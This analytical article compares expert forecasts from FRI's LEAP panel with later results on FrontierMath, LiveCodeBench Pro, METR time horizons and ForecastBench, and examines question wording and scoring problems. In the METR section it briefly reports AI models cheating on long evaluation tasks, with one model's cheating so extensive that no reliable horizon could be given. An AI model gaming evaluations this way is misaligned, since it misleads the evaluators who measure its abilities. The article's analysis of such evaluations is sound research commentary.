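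The same calculation in reverse shows how little we can infer from the published figure. If she had answered 23% with the same expectations about her colleagues, her probability of rapid progress would have been about 5%. If she had instead expected 60% of them to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and nobody to choose it otherwise, that probability would have been 38%.

All this assumes that members answered the question as asked, which titotal doubts. The text ran to three and a half pages, mostly about the scenarios, and didn't repeat the question at the end. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question. FRI itself described it in a footnote as a question about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. If some members gave a probability and others gave a share, better reporting can't give the average a clear meaning.

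It was also somewhat unclear who would be voting. FRI told members that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel and economists 10%, but the actual shares were 22% and 20%. FRI had said it would recruit a new panel with the original mix if the panel changed significantly. This uncertainty probably matters less than the wording, since the groups of experts gave similar forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same correction in *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. But FRI defended the question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a count of votes gives it an observable answer for scoring accuracy.

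Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, added that it can be useful to separate a person's opinion from their forecast of other people's opinions. Even if Bob will call progress rapid whatever happens, his prediction of what his colleagues will say is still informative, and FRI can reward him if it is accurate. Karger also pointed out that none of the report's five main findings depended on this question alone.

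On that last point, titotal agreed. But one number can't separate Bob's opinion of AI from his opinion of the panel. Bob could answer 50% because he sees an even chance of rapid progress and trusts the panel to recognise it, or because he thinks that panelists choose at random. FRI's defence justifies asking for a vote share as well as a probability, but not treating them as the same thing.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario assumes too much progress. It includes household robots that make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, which Bouchard thought very unlikely. Anyone who expects less progress than that still has to choose "slow" as the best match. One of the report's authors replied that other members had read the same long, detailed description and complained that the slow scenario had already arrived.

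As a remedy, titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding questions that FRI can score, such as what share of panelists would recognise rapid progress if it happened. This would be a better design for a new panel, but replacing the old question would make the results less comparable with Wave 1. The expert in the example could believe throughout that the chance is 23%, answer 35% to the old question and 23% to the new one, and appear to have become 12 points more sceptical.

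LEAP's Wave 1 and its February 2026 survey on AI and the economy both produced a figure of 23% for rapid progress, but the two figures measure different things. The Wave 1 figure is the average vote share that all experts predicted for that scenario. In the later survey, members gave the probability of each scenario directly, and 23% was the median among industry and policy experts. The matching figures therefore don't show that opinions stayed the same.

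FRI could avoid this problem by repeating the old question unchanged and asking the new one alongside it. It could also give each version to a random half of the panel to measure how much the wording matters. The background material needs the same care, because if FRI repeats the work-hours question with a starting figure of 4.1% instead of 2%, some forecasts may rise for that reason alone.

### The waves so far

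The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) still uses questions that the panel itself resolves. It reports that in Wave 8 it asked for the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists before 2100. This wording avoids confusing probabilities with vote shares, but the answer still depends partly on how panelists expect their colleagues to judge.

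The slow and rapid scenarios now also serve as assumptions in other questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, for instance, the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. FRI will first have to decide which scenario occurred, and can then check only the forecast for that scenario.

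Capability questions are unevenly spread across the waves. FrontierMath appeared in Wave 1 as a single score and in Wave 3 as part of an average over several benchmarks, so the two sets of forecasts aren't directly comparable. The table covers the ten waves up to July 2026.

| Wave | Dates | Main subject | Capability questions or topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June–August 2025 | General AI progress | Best FrontierMath score; slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030; cognitive limitations |
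| 2 | 18 August–15 September 2025 | AI in science | Help with a Millennium Prize Problem; cognitive limitations in 2030 |
| 3 | Completed by 10 November 2025 | Adoption and social impact | Average scores of the best open-weight models (which anyone can download) and closed models in mathematics, software engineering and abstract reasoning |
| 4–7 | Late 2025 to April 2026 | AI research and development (Wave 4); security and geopolitics; economic effects; robotics | AI-driven research; robotics |
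| 8 | 20 April–11 May 2026 | Long-term capabilities and impact | 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five; artificial general intelligence; date of rapid progress |
| 9 | 19 May–10 June 2026 | Major risks | Slow and rapid progress as assumptions |
| 10 | 16 June–7 July 2026 | Benefits | Slow and rapid progress as assumptions |

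## Forecasts of mathematics and coding scores against results

The FrontierMath question and a question about LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark, now have at least partial results. The median expert's first forecast was too low on both. The question about the Millennium Prize Problems has no result yet, and its outcome could depend as much on a mathematics institute's rules as on AI.

### FrontierMath

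The Wave 1 question covered FrontierMath's first three tiers of difficulty. Tier 1 makes up a quarter of the problems and is close to the level of mathematical olympiads and top undergraduates. Tier 2 makes up half and requires serious graduate training, and Tier 3 makes up the remaining quarter and requires a specialist in the relevant field. Members knew the best score was 19%. They also saw that in March 2025 o3-mini, another OpenAI model, had solved only 15.6% of Tier 1 and 5.8% of Tier 3.

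Murphy and colleagues report these forecasts, and say that superforecasters' answers were similar to the experts'.

| End of | Median expert | Middle half of experts' central forecasts | Experts' median 25th and 75th percentiles | Median member of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27.3% to 37.5% | 23.3% to 41.3% | 27% |
| 2027 | 55% | 41.3% to 70% | 38% to 70% | 38% |
| 2030 | 75% | 60% to 90% | 51.6% to 93% | 50% |

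Members with high forecasts pointed out how quickly models had mastered earlier benchmarks. On MATH, an older and easier set of problems, scores rose from 7% in 2021 to 72% in 2023 and 90% in 2024. These members also argued that mathematics suits current training methods, because a computer can often check the model's answers and reward correct ones. Some expected large gains from letting models do more computation on each problem. One thought that o3 or o4-mini could already score well over 30% that way.

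Members with low forecasts thought the fastest progress was over. They worried about a shortage of good mathematical writing to train on, since published data rarely include the long chains of reasoning that the problems require. A mathematician among them, who thought complex mathematics takes a creativity that linguistic patterns can't supply, doubted that language models would ever excel at it. Others doubted that AI companies cared enough about mathematics to keep improving their models at it.

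Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29% in August 2025. According to Murphy and colleagues, this was still the best score when they published their report on 10 November. It was close to the forecast of 31% for the end of the year, but by then the best score had reached 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which reviews another survey that asked about the same benchmark.

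The median expert's first forecast was almost 10 points too low, and at least three-quarters of the experts had a central forecast below the result. The miss was moderate, since the result of 40.7% was just inside the range given by the experts' median percentiles, 23.3% to 41.3%. The public did worse, with a median 75th percentile of 35%.

The S-score puts a number on the difference. A member who gave exactly the experts' three median percentiles would have lost:

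0.25 × (40.7 − 23.3) + 0.5 × (40.7 − 31) + 0.25 × (41.3 − 40.7) = 9.4 points

A member who gave the public's three, which were 20%, 27% and 35%, would have lost 16.3 points.

Extrapolating the recent trend in a straight line would have beaten both. One expert wrote that the best score had been rising by around 5 points every couple of months. Starting from 19% in mid-April, that rate gives about 40% at the end of December. The median expert's forecast of 31% implied a slowdown to little more than half that rate. The extrapolation's success is partly luck, because Murphy and colleagues note that the actual rise up to August was slightly slower than this expert had said.

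The people in the other survey did much better. The publication AI Digest surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025, and their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%. Most had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than LEAP's experts.

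Survey respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the others did, but they were no more accurate overall. The survey first listed the best FrontierMath score as 2%, then updated it to 24% after OpenAI announced o3. That was higher than the score LEAP's members saw months later. Respondents as a whole forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88%, against a result of 80.9%), and too low a score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks (62%, against 82%).

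#### The 2027 and 2030 forecasts

The best score rose further in the first half of 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The median member of the public had expected that score at the end of 2030. The median expert had expected 55% at the end of 2027, at least a year and a half after the model's result.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to much of it, which complicates this score. At the time, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them, while Epoch AI withheld the other 53 solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. The gap may be chance, since its standard error is nearly 8 points with only 53 problems in the smaller group. If the gap came from training on the problems, FRI could adjust or disqualify the score.

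A larger complication is that many of the FrontierMath problems were wrong. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. In a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems, so 128 of the original 300 in these tiers were flawed.

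Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. Soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. A model had therefore passed 75% on the corrected problems by about the middle of 2026, more than four years before the median expert expected. OpenAI's exclusive access can't explain this result, because Anthropic is a competitor.

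It is much less clear whether any model has passed 75% on the original problems, or even could. Suppose that each of the 128 errors caused Epoch AI's answer key to reject the right answer. A flawless mathematician would then have solved 172 of 300, or 57%. A model that could solve 87% of the sound problems would have scored:

0.87 × 172 ÷ 300 = 50%

This is exactly what GPT-5.4 Pro scored. In this extreme case, the corrections would account for the whole rise from 50% to 87%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the errors may have been harmless. But if about six in ten of them caused right answers to be marked wrong, no one could have scored 75% without giving some of the same wrong answers that were in the key.

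FRI's rule keeps the target of LEAP's question fixed by tying it to the April 2025 problems, as long as FRI can still have models tested on them. The question would therefore also keep the errors in those problems.

Under a literal reading of the rule, the median expert's forecasts of 55% for 2027 and 75% for 2030 might turn out to be too high, even though a model can already solve nearly nine in ten of the corrected problems. Members who doubted that AI could do difficult mathematics would then score well because of mistakes in the answer key. Both forecasts were too low on the corrected set, which is a better guide to whether members understood where AI was heading, since they had no reason to think that so much of the key was wrong.

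The 2025 forecast is less affected because the score members started from and the 40.7% result both came from the original problems. If anything, the errors lowered the result and made the miss look smaller.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even higher score, 98%, but on Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, which the LEAP question excludes. A model that can solve nearly all of those can presumably solve most of the easier ones too.

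### LiveCodeBench Pro

FRI asked about coding in Wave 4, between 20 November and 20 December 2025. It chose LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, because models that program well might speed up AI research. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Superforecasters disagreed widely about the 2030 score, and a quarter of them expected at least 60%.

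After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. In its post on the wave, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The forecast for 2026 was 19 points too low, and the model matched the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

Those numbers are less precise than they look, because there were only 15 problems and each is worth about 6.7 percentage points.

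| Problems solved | Score | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | Best single model when FRI asked the question |
| 2 | 13.3% | Roughly the median expert's forecast for 2026 |
| 3 | 20% | All problems that any model had solved by then |
| 5 | 33.3% | GPT-5.2, and the median expert's forecast for 2030 |

The median expert expected a model to score 14%, or about two of the 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. If we treat the 15 problems as a sample from all the hard problems the benchmark could have included, GPT-5.2's score has a standard error of about 12 points, so the model could be quite a bit better or worse at hard programming problems than its score suggests. The forecast was still too low for FRI's question, which was about the published score, but the size of the miss is weak evidence of how far experts had misjudged the underlying skill.

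#### Why changing problem sets favour high scores

LiveCodeBench Pro's problems change over time, so a later set might be harder and the best model might score below 33% on it. FRI says the question will resolve to at least 33% even if that happens.

An invented model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that it has a 20% chance of solving each problem, and that it never improves. On a set of 15 problems, it has a 16.4% chance of solving five or more. If it tries four different sets in a year, the chance that it scores 33% or more at least once is:

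1 − (1 − 0.164)⁴ = 51%

A model that solves 20% of problems on average has an even chance of a best score of 33% or higher. The chance is even greater when several companies each test several models. The best score can only overstate a model's average, because an unlucky result doesn't lower the best score.

A careful forecaster would allow for this by answering somewhat above the ability they expected models to have, because members who forecast ability alone would tend to be too low even if they judged it perfectly. This effect explains little of the 2026 miss so far, because GPT-5.2 got its 33% on a single set, but it will matter more for 2030. If FRI counts earlier scores in the same way for that date, the median forecast of 33% can only turn out to be exactly right or too low.

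#### Had models already solved three of the problems?

A reader who commented on FRI's post objected that GPT-5.2's score exaggerates the advance. When FRI asked the question, four models had each solved one of the 15 problems, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two of which no model had solved before.

The objection is good if the aim is to measure how much AI in general improved, because some of the jump came from the fact that a single model could now do what previously took several. That is still progress for anyone who uses only one model, and FRI's question was about the best score of one model. A model's failures also have to count against it. Otherwise, a company could improve its standing by releasing many poor models that each solved a different problem.

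But the objection doesn't justify the experts' forecast. If models had already solved three of the problems between them, a new model that could solve just those three would score 20%, which is above the median forecast of 14% for the whole of 2026. Anyone who checked which problems the leading models had solved, instead of looking only at their scores, had a reason to forecast a higher score.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

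In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for solving each. Mathematicians have solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six include the Riemann hypothesis, P versus NP, and a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In Wave 2, FRI asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

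The median expert forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers, but individual experts differed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of expert forecasts were at least 95%, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the wave, many members with high forecasts relied on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might do it within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. These members also cited AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath.

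Members with low forecasts replied that olympiad problems have known solution methods and take an afternoon, while a mathematician can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. They noted that models were then solving fewer than 10% of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems. One expert cited the president of the CMI, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Others said that developers can reward a model for reaching known answers, but that it is harder to create suitable training problems that go beyond what human experts can do.

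The Tier 4 argument looks much weaker now that OpenAI reports a score of 98% on that tier. The larger disagreement remains unsettled, because every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author knew, and a model can score well without inventing the kind of new theory that an open problem might need.

#### What counts as solving one

The question resolves as yes only if there are credible reports from the CMI that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, FRI will ask five mathematicians who specialise in the field, and a majority must agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

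The CMI has rules of its own, and one superforecaster's answer shows how much they can matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who is also a co-author of the LEAP report, explains that the CMI considers a problem solved only if three conditions hold:

- A qualifying outlet has published the solution.
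- At least two years have passed since publication.
- Mathematicians around the world have generally accepted it.

Mayland concluded that a "yes" by the end of 2027 would require publication by the end of 2025, followed by almost immediate approval from the CMI. He put the chance at 2%. For the Poincaré conjecture, the CMI announced that the solution qualified about seven years after publication.

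For the later dates, Mayland was much more optimistic than the panel. He gave 40% for 2030, while the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave about 20%, and he gave 80% for 2040. He took Hassabis's statement seriously and thought that other members might have given it too little weight or not seen it. He also considered that machines can find some things easy that people find very hard, so a problem's difficulty for mathematicians might be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. He thought he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it.

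The median expert's 10% for 2027 is five times Mayland's figure. Some members may not have known about the two-year rule, although several with low forecasts mentioned it. Others may have read the question differently. FRI's criteria require credible reports from the CMI that a solution "has been found", but not that the CMI has awarded the prize or that its conditions for awarding it have been met. If the CMI's president announced in 2027 that an AI's proof was correct, one could reasonably argue that this met the criteria.

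#### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes claim

This ambiguity became important in September 2026, when OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem. A company's announcement doesn't meet any of the CMI's three conditions. Even a complete and correct solution published in a qualifying outlet that month would not meet the two-year condition until September 2028. Line-by-line checking by software might persuade mathematicians sooner, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

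On Mayland's reading, the claim is therefore about nine months too late to affect the answer for 2027. It could still lead to a "yes" for 2030 if it is published by the end of 2028 and the CMI acts quickly. If the CMI took seven years again, even a correct proof from 2026 would count only towards the 2040 date.

The choice of reading would greatly affect members' scores if, for example, the proof were correct and the CMI said so publicly in 2027 but had to wait before it could award the prize.

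| Forecast for 2027 | Brier loss if a public statement is enough | Brier loss if the two-year rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |

The mathematics would be the same in both columns. A member who knew the CMI's rules could get an excellent score for 2027 while being completely wrong about what AI could do, so a "no" in 2027 would be poor evidence that the panel judged AI's mathematical ability well. The 2030 and 2040 dates are better tests because they leave more time for the CMI to act, but a single yes-or-no result still can't show whether 20% or 60% was the right probability.

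If people and AI worked on a solution together, it could also be difficult to decide how much AI contributed. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in August 2026, compared with 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. FRI's test is stricter, because its five mathematicians would have to judge what people could have achieved without AI. Two panels of specialists could easily disagree about that, particularly if AI only sped up calculations that the people working with it already knew how to do.

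## Forecasts of task length and forecasting skill against results

FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro scores cannot exceed 100%. In Wave 8, FRI asked about the length of task that AI can complete, which has no such limit. In Wave 5, it asked when AI would predict events better than superforecasters do. Results so far suggest that the median expert was too cautious on both questions, but both measurements are in doubt.

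### How METR calculates an 80% time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, tests AI models on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An 80% time horizon of two hours means a model should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take such a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster than the person.

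METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates.
2. It runs each model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
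3. It fits a logistic curve, which shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The curve has two adjustable numbers. If t is the length of a task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

Setting this to 0.8 gives:

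80% horizon = h ÷ 4^(1/b)

A model can therefore have a longer 50% horizon than another model but a shorter 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.4 hours for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini's 80% horizon was about 90 minutes, compared with 70 for Claude, because Claude's success rate fell more gradually as tasks got longer.

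The curve is defined by only two numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. In a note on the method's limits, a main author of METR's original paper on time horizons warns that a model's 80% horizon can fall because the model got better at hard tasks. The same author calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought".

### What the panel expected

When Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, which matches Gemini's value. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year and of the date when a model would reach 8 hours.

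| Group | Median for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | Median year for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 216 days | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 209 days | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 255 days | 2037 |

Each doubling time is the number of days in the period divided by the number of doublings. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is log₂(3.4 ÷ 1.5) = 1.18 doublings, which over the 255 days left in the year gives a doubling time of 216 days.

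Horizons had been growing much faster than that. According to Metavert, METR's current fit for models since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days, or 4.2 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. This is the trend for 50% horizons, but METR finds the 80% trend very similar. If it had continued from 1.5 hours, the year would have ended at:

1.5 × 2^(255/129) = 5.9 hours

Even with a doubling time of 158 days, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 4.6 hours by the end of 2026. The experts' forecast is much closer to the 3.4 hours implied by METR's original finding that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Some panel members may have used this older, better-known doubling time.

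No steady growth trend explains the median expert's forecast of 2030 for an 8-hour horizon. The median expert allowed about eight months for the horizon to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, a factor of 2.27, but between three and four years for it to grow from 3.4 to 8 hours, a factor of 2.35. The exact gap depends on when in 2030 a model reaches 8 hours. The doubling time would have to rise from 7 months to between 29 and 39 months. With steady growth from April 2026, a model would reach 8 hours in February 2027 on the recent trend and in September 2027 on the older one.

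The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown, to a doubling time of 10 to 20 months. The public's answers imply that each doubling after 2026 would take more than seven years.

### Could the slowdown be an illusion?

The expert who gave the median answer for 2026 may not be the one who gave the median date for task length to reach 8 hours. Comparing medians from different questions can therefore mislead, but that alone can't produce this slowdown.

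At least some experts must have expected growth to slow. If they had all expected steady growth from 1.5 hours and disagreed only about its speed, those who expected faster growth would have given both a longer horizon for 2026 and an earlier date for 8 hours. The same person would then have been in the middle on both questions. With steady growth, an answer of 3.4 hours for 2026 implies reaching 8 hours in September 2027, while reaching 8 hours in 2030 implies an answer of only about 2 hours for 2026.

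The starting point matters more for the 2026 forecast. METR published Gemini 3.1 Pro's result about two months after the model's release in February. Counting from the release instead would make the implied doubling time about 270 days. But the record at the end of the year will probably also belong to a model released a few months earlier, so the delays should roughly cancel.

Gemini's result may also have been high by chance, since the other leading models released between November and March had 80% horizons of 49 to 70 minutes. But even starting from 70 minutes, the recent trend would lead to 4.6 hours by the end of the year. Neither adjustment affects the median expert's forecast that going from 3.4 to 8 hours would take three or four years.

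There are better arguments for expecting slower growth in general. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rises fairly steadily with length outside that range. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

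Some of the recent rapid growth may have come from crossing this easy stretch, which is a good reason to doubt the 5.9 hours. But it doesn't explain a sharp slowdown after 3.4 hours, because models are well past the easy stretch by then.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in the time horizon will return to its slower pre-2024 pace in 2026 or 2027. By then, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, would make up a sizable share of spending on computing power, and companies could no longer increase that share so quickly. Even at the slower pace, about threefold a year by the essay's estimate, the horizon would grow from 3.4 to 8 hours by October 2027.

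The most plausible innocent explanation is that some members expected AI to keep improving beyond the range that METR's test can measure. Among the recent models that Metavert lists, the 50% horizon is about four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. A model with an 80% horizon of 8 hours would therefore have a 50% horizon of roughly 32 to 80 hours, and METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

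METR's warning appeared three days before the survey closed, but the problem was already visible. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less. METR also skips some models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons. A member who thought METR would struggle to keep up could reasonably give a late date for 8 hours while expecting AI to reach that level much sooner.

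This would make the forecast of 2030 partly a forecast about METR, whereas FRI presents it as a forecast of when AI will be able to complete eight-hour tasks. But for this to explain a date as late as 2030, members would have to expect METR to go for years without building a longer test.

### What METR measured next

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 9% below the experts'.

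Some members may have answered after seeing this result, so the medians could mix forecasts made with and without it. Companies had probably reached this level earlier. Metavert reports that METR, in a risk report covering mid-February to mid-March, judged that the companies' best internal models likely had 80% horizons of 3 to 4 hours. A member who considered only published models would have missed most of a year's expected progress, already made inside the companies.

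The Mythos result of 3 hours and 6 minutes has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. That range includes all three groups' medians for 2026 and the 5.9 hours from the recent trend. The result can settle a question about METR's published figures, but it can't show which forecast was closest to what the model could really do.

#### When the tasks run out

Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. If a model solves most of those too, its 50% horizon (the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%) lies beyond the longest tasks, and curves with very different horizons fit the data almost equally well. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 17.4 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55.1 hours.

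The 80% horizon is more reliable because it falls among shorter tasks, and METR has more of those. But the same two numbers determine both horizons, so poor information about long tasks also affects the 80% horizon.

Cheating makes the problem worse. On tasks longer than 8 hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that in June METR calculated three values for its 50% horizon:

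| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these robust and gave no 80% horizon. In September, METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before its release using five tasks, including a speed contest in AI development and a test of conceptual reasoning. METR wanted to find out whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own research, which can't be determined from a time horizon alone. METR (2026) describes the assessment as preliminary.

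On 20 November, METR presented new time-horizon measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Time horizons still grew exponentially on work that a computer can check automatically, but models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful.

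If the 80% horizon has also kept growing, the median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours for 2026 was too low, because a model needs to beat Mythos Preview by only 10% to pass it. But changing the tasks alone can change a model's estimated horizon by more than that. When METR switched to its current set of tasks in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

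FRI could have to choose between the old tasks, which can't measure the best models well, and the new ones, whose results aren't comparable with the 1.5 hours that members started from. Testing Gemini 3.1 Pro on the new tasks as well would help. If its horizon there were 2 hours, for instance, a new record of 4 hours would be 1 doubling since April. That is less than the 1.18 doublings the median expert expected, even though 4 hours is above 3.4 hours.

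### When AI will beat superforecasters

FRI also runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI systems give probabilities for future events. Nobody knows the answers yet, so the systems can't have memorised them. Some questions come from databases of things like share prices and economic statistics, and others come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

FRI compares the systems with superforecasters, but it last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and the latest systems answer entirely different questions. FRI therefore adjusts each Brier score, where lower is better, for question difficulty, so a score of 0.10 on hard questions can rank above 0.09 on easy ones.

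In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, FRI asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' median score from 2024. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) own extrapolation gave an earlier date than the median expert did. According to its *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a score of 0.101 in October 2025 and superforecasters had 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and FRI estimated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The median expert's date was about two years after the end of that interval.

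One superforecaster on the panel gave a reason to expect a delay. They argued that beating the median score is harder than being competitive with it, and predicted that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". AI would need to be well calibrated on many unusual kinds of question and avoid unwarranted confidence.

#### The dispute over "bullish"

FRI's blog post on Wave 5 called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress". Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the post left out an important part of the full report.

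Many panel members thought AI was good at questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, but struggled with geopolitics. Others thought the benchmark favoured AI, because the human score stays fixed while companies can keep entering new systems. One respondent wrote that, with enough attempts, a system would eventually beat the score by chance. Good Judgment says superforecasters were among those who made such criticisms most explicitly.

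Good Judgment has a point. A member could answer 2028 because they think AI will soon be excellent at forecasting or because they think the target is easy to hit, and only the first reason is bullish. But the post did say that the significance of the achievement was "debated", so it didn't hide the disagreement. The omission doesn't change any of the forecasts either. FRI could have separated the two views by asking when AI would beat a fresh team of superforecasters on the same questions at the same time.

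#### Results so far

Early rankings were unreliable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only database questions. By April, once more outcomes were known, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

By July the evidence was stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was 0.41. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. There could still be a real gap too small for the test to detect.

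The difference between matching superforecasters and beating them matters for the Wave 5 question. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by a company that works on AI forecasting, notes that the superforecasters' median was still first overall in July. Cassi's system had overtaken it on market questions. FRI considers these in some ways the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

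Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that the systems might simply be copying the market price, which forecasters see. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how well a forecaster would do by copying the market price. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price on market questions. None had clearly done better after correcting for the number of forecasters tested. Without that correction, about 26 forecasters would appear to beat the market by luck, given 527 tests and the usual 5% threshold. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it.

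This weakens both Cassi's claim and the case for treating the superforecasters as a demanding standard. If neither can clearly beat the market price they both saw, ForecastBench's market questions aren't a good way to tell which has better judgment.

Good Judgment's complaint about the old human score is harder to dismiss. The superforecasters of 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, although they normally discuss questions and update their forecasts. FRI acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

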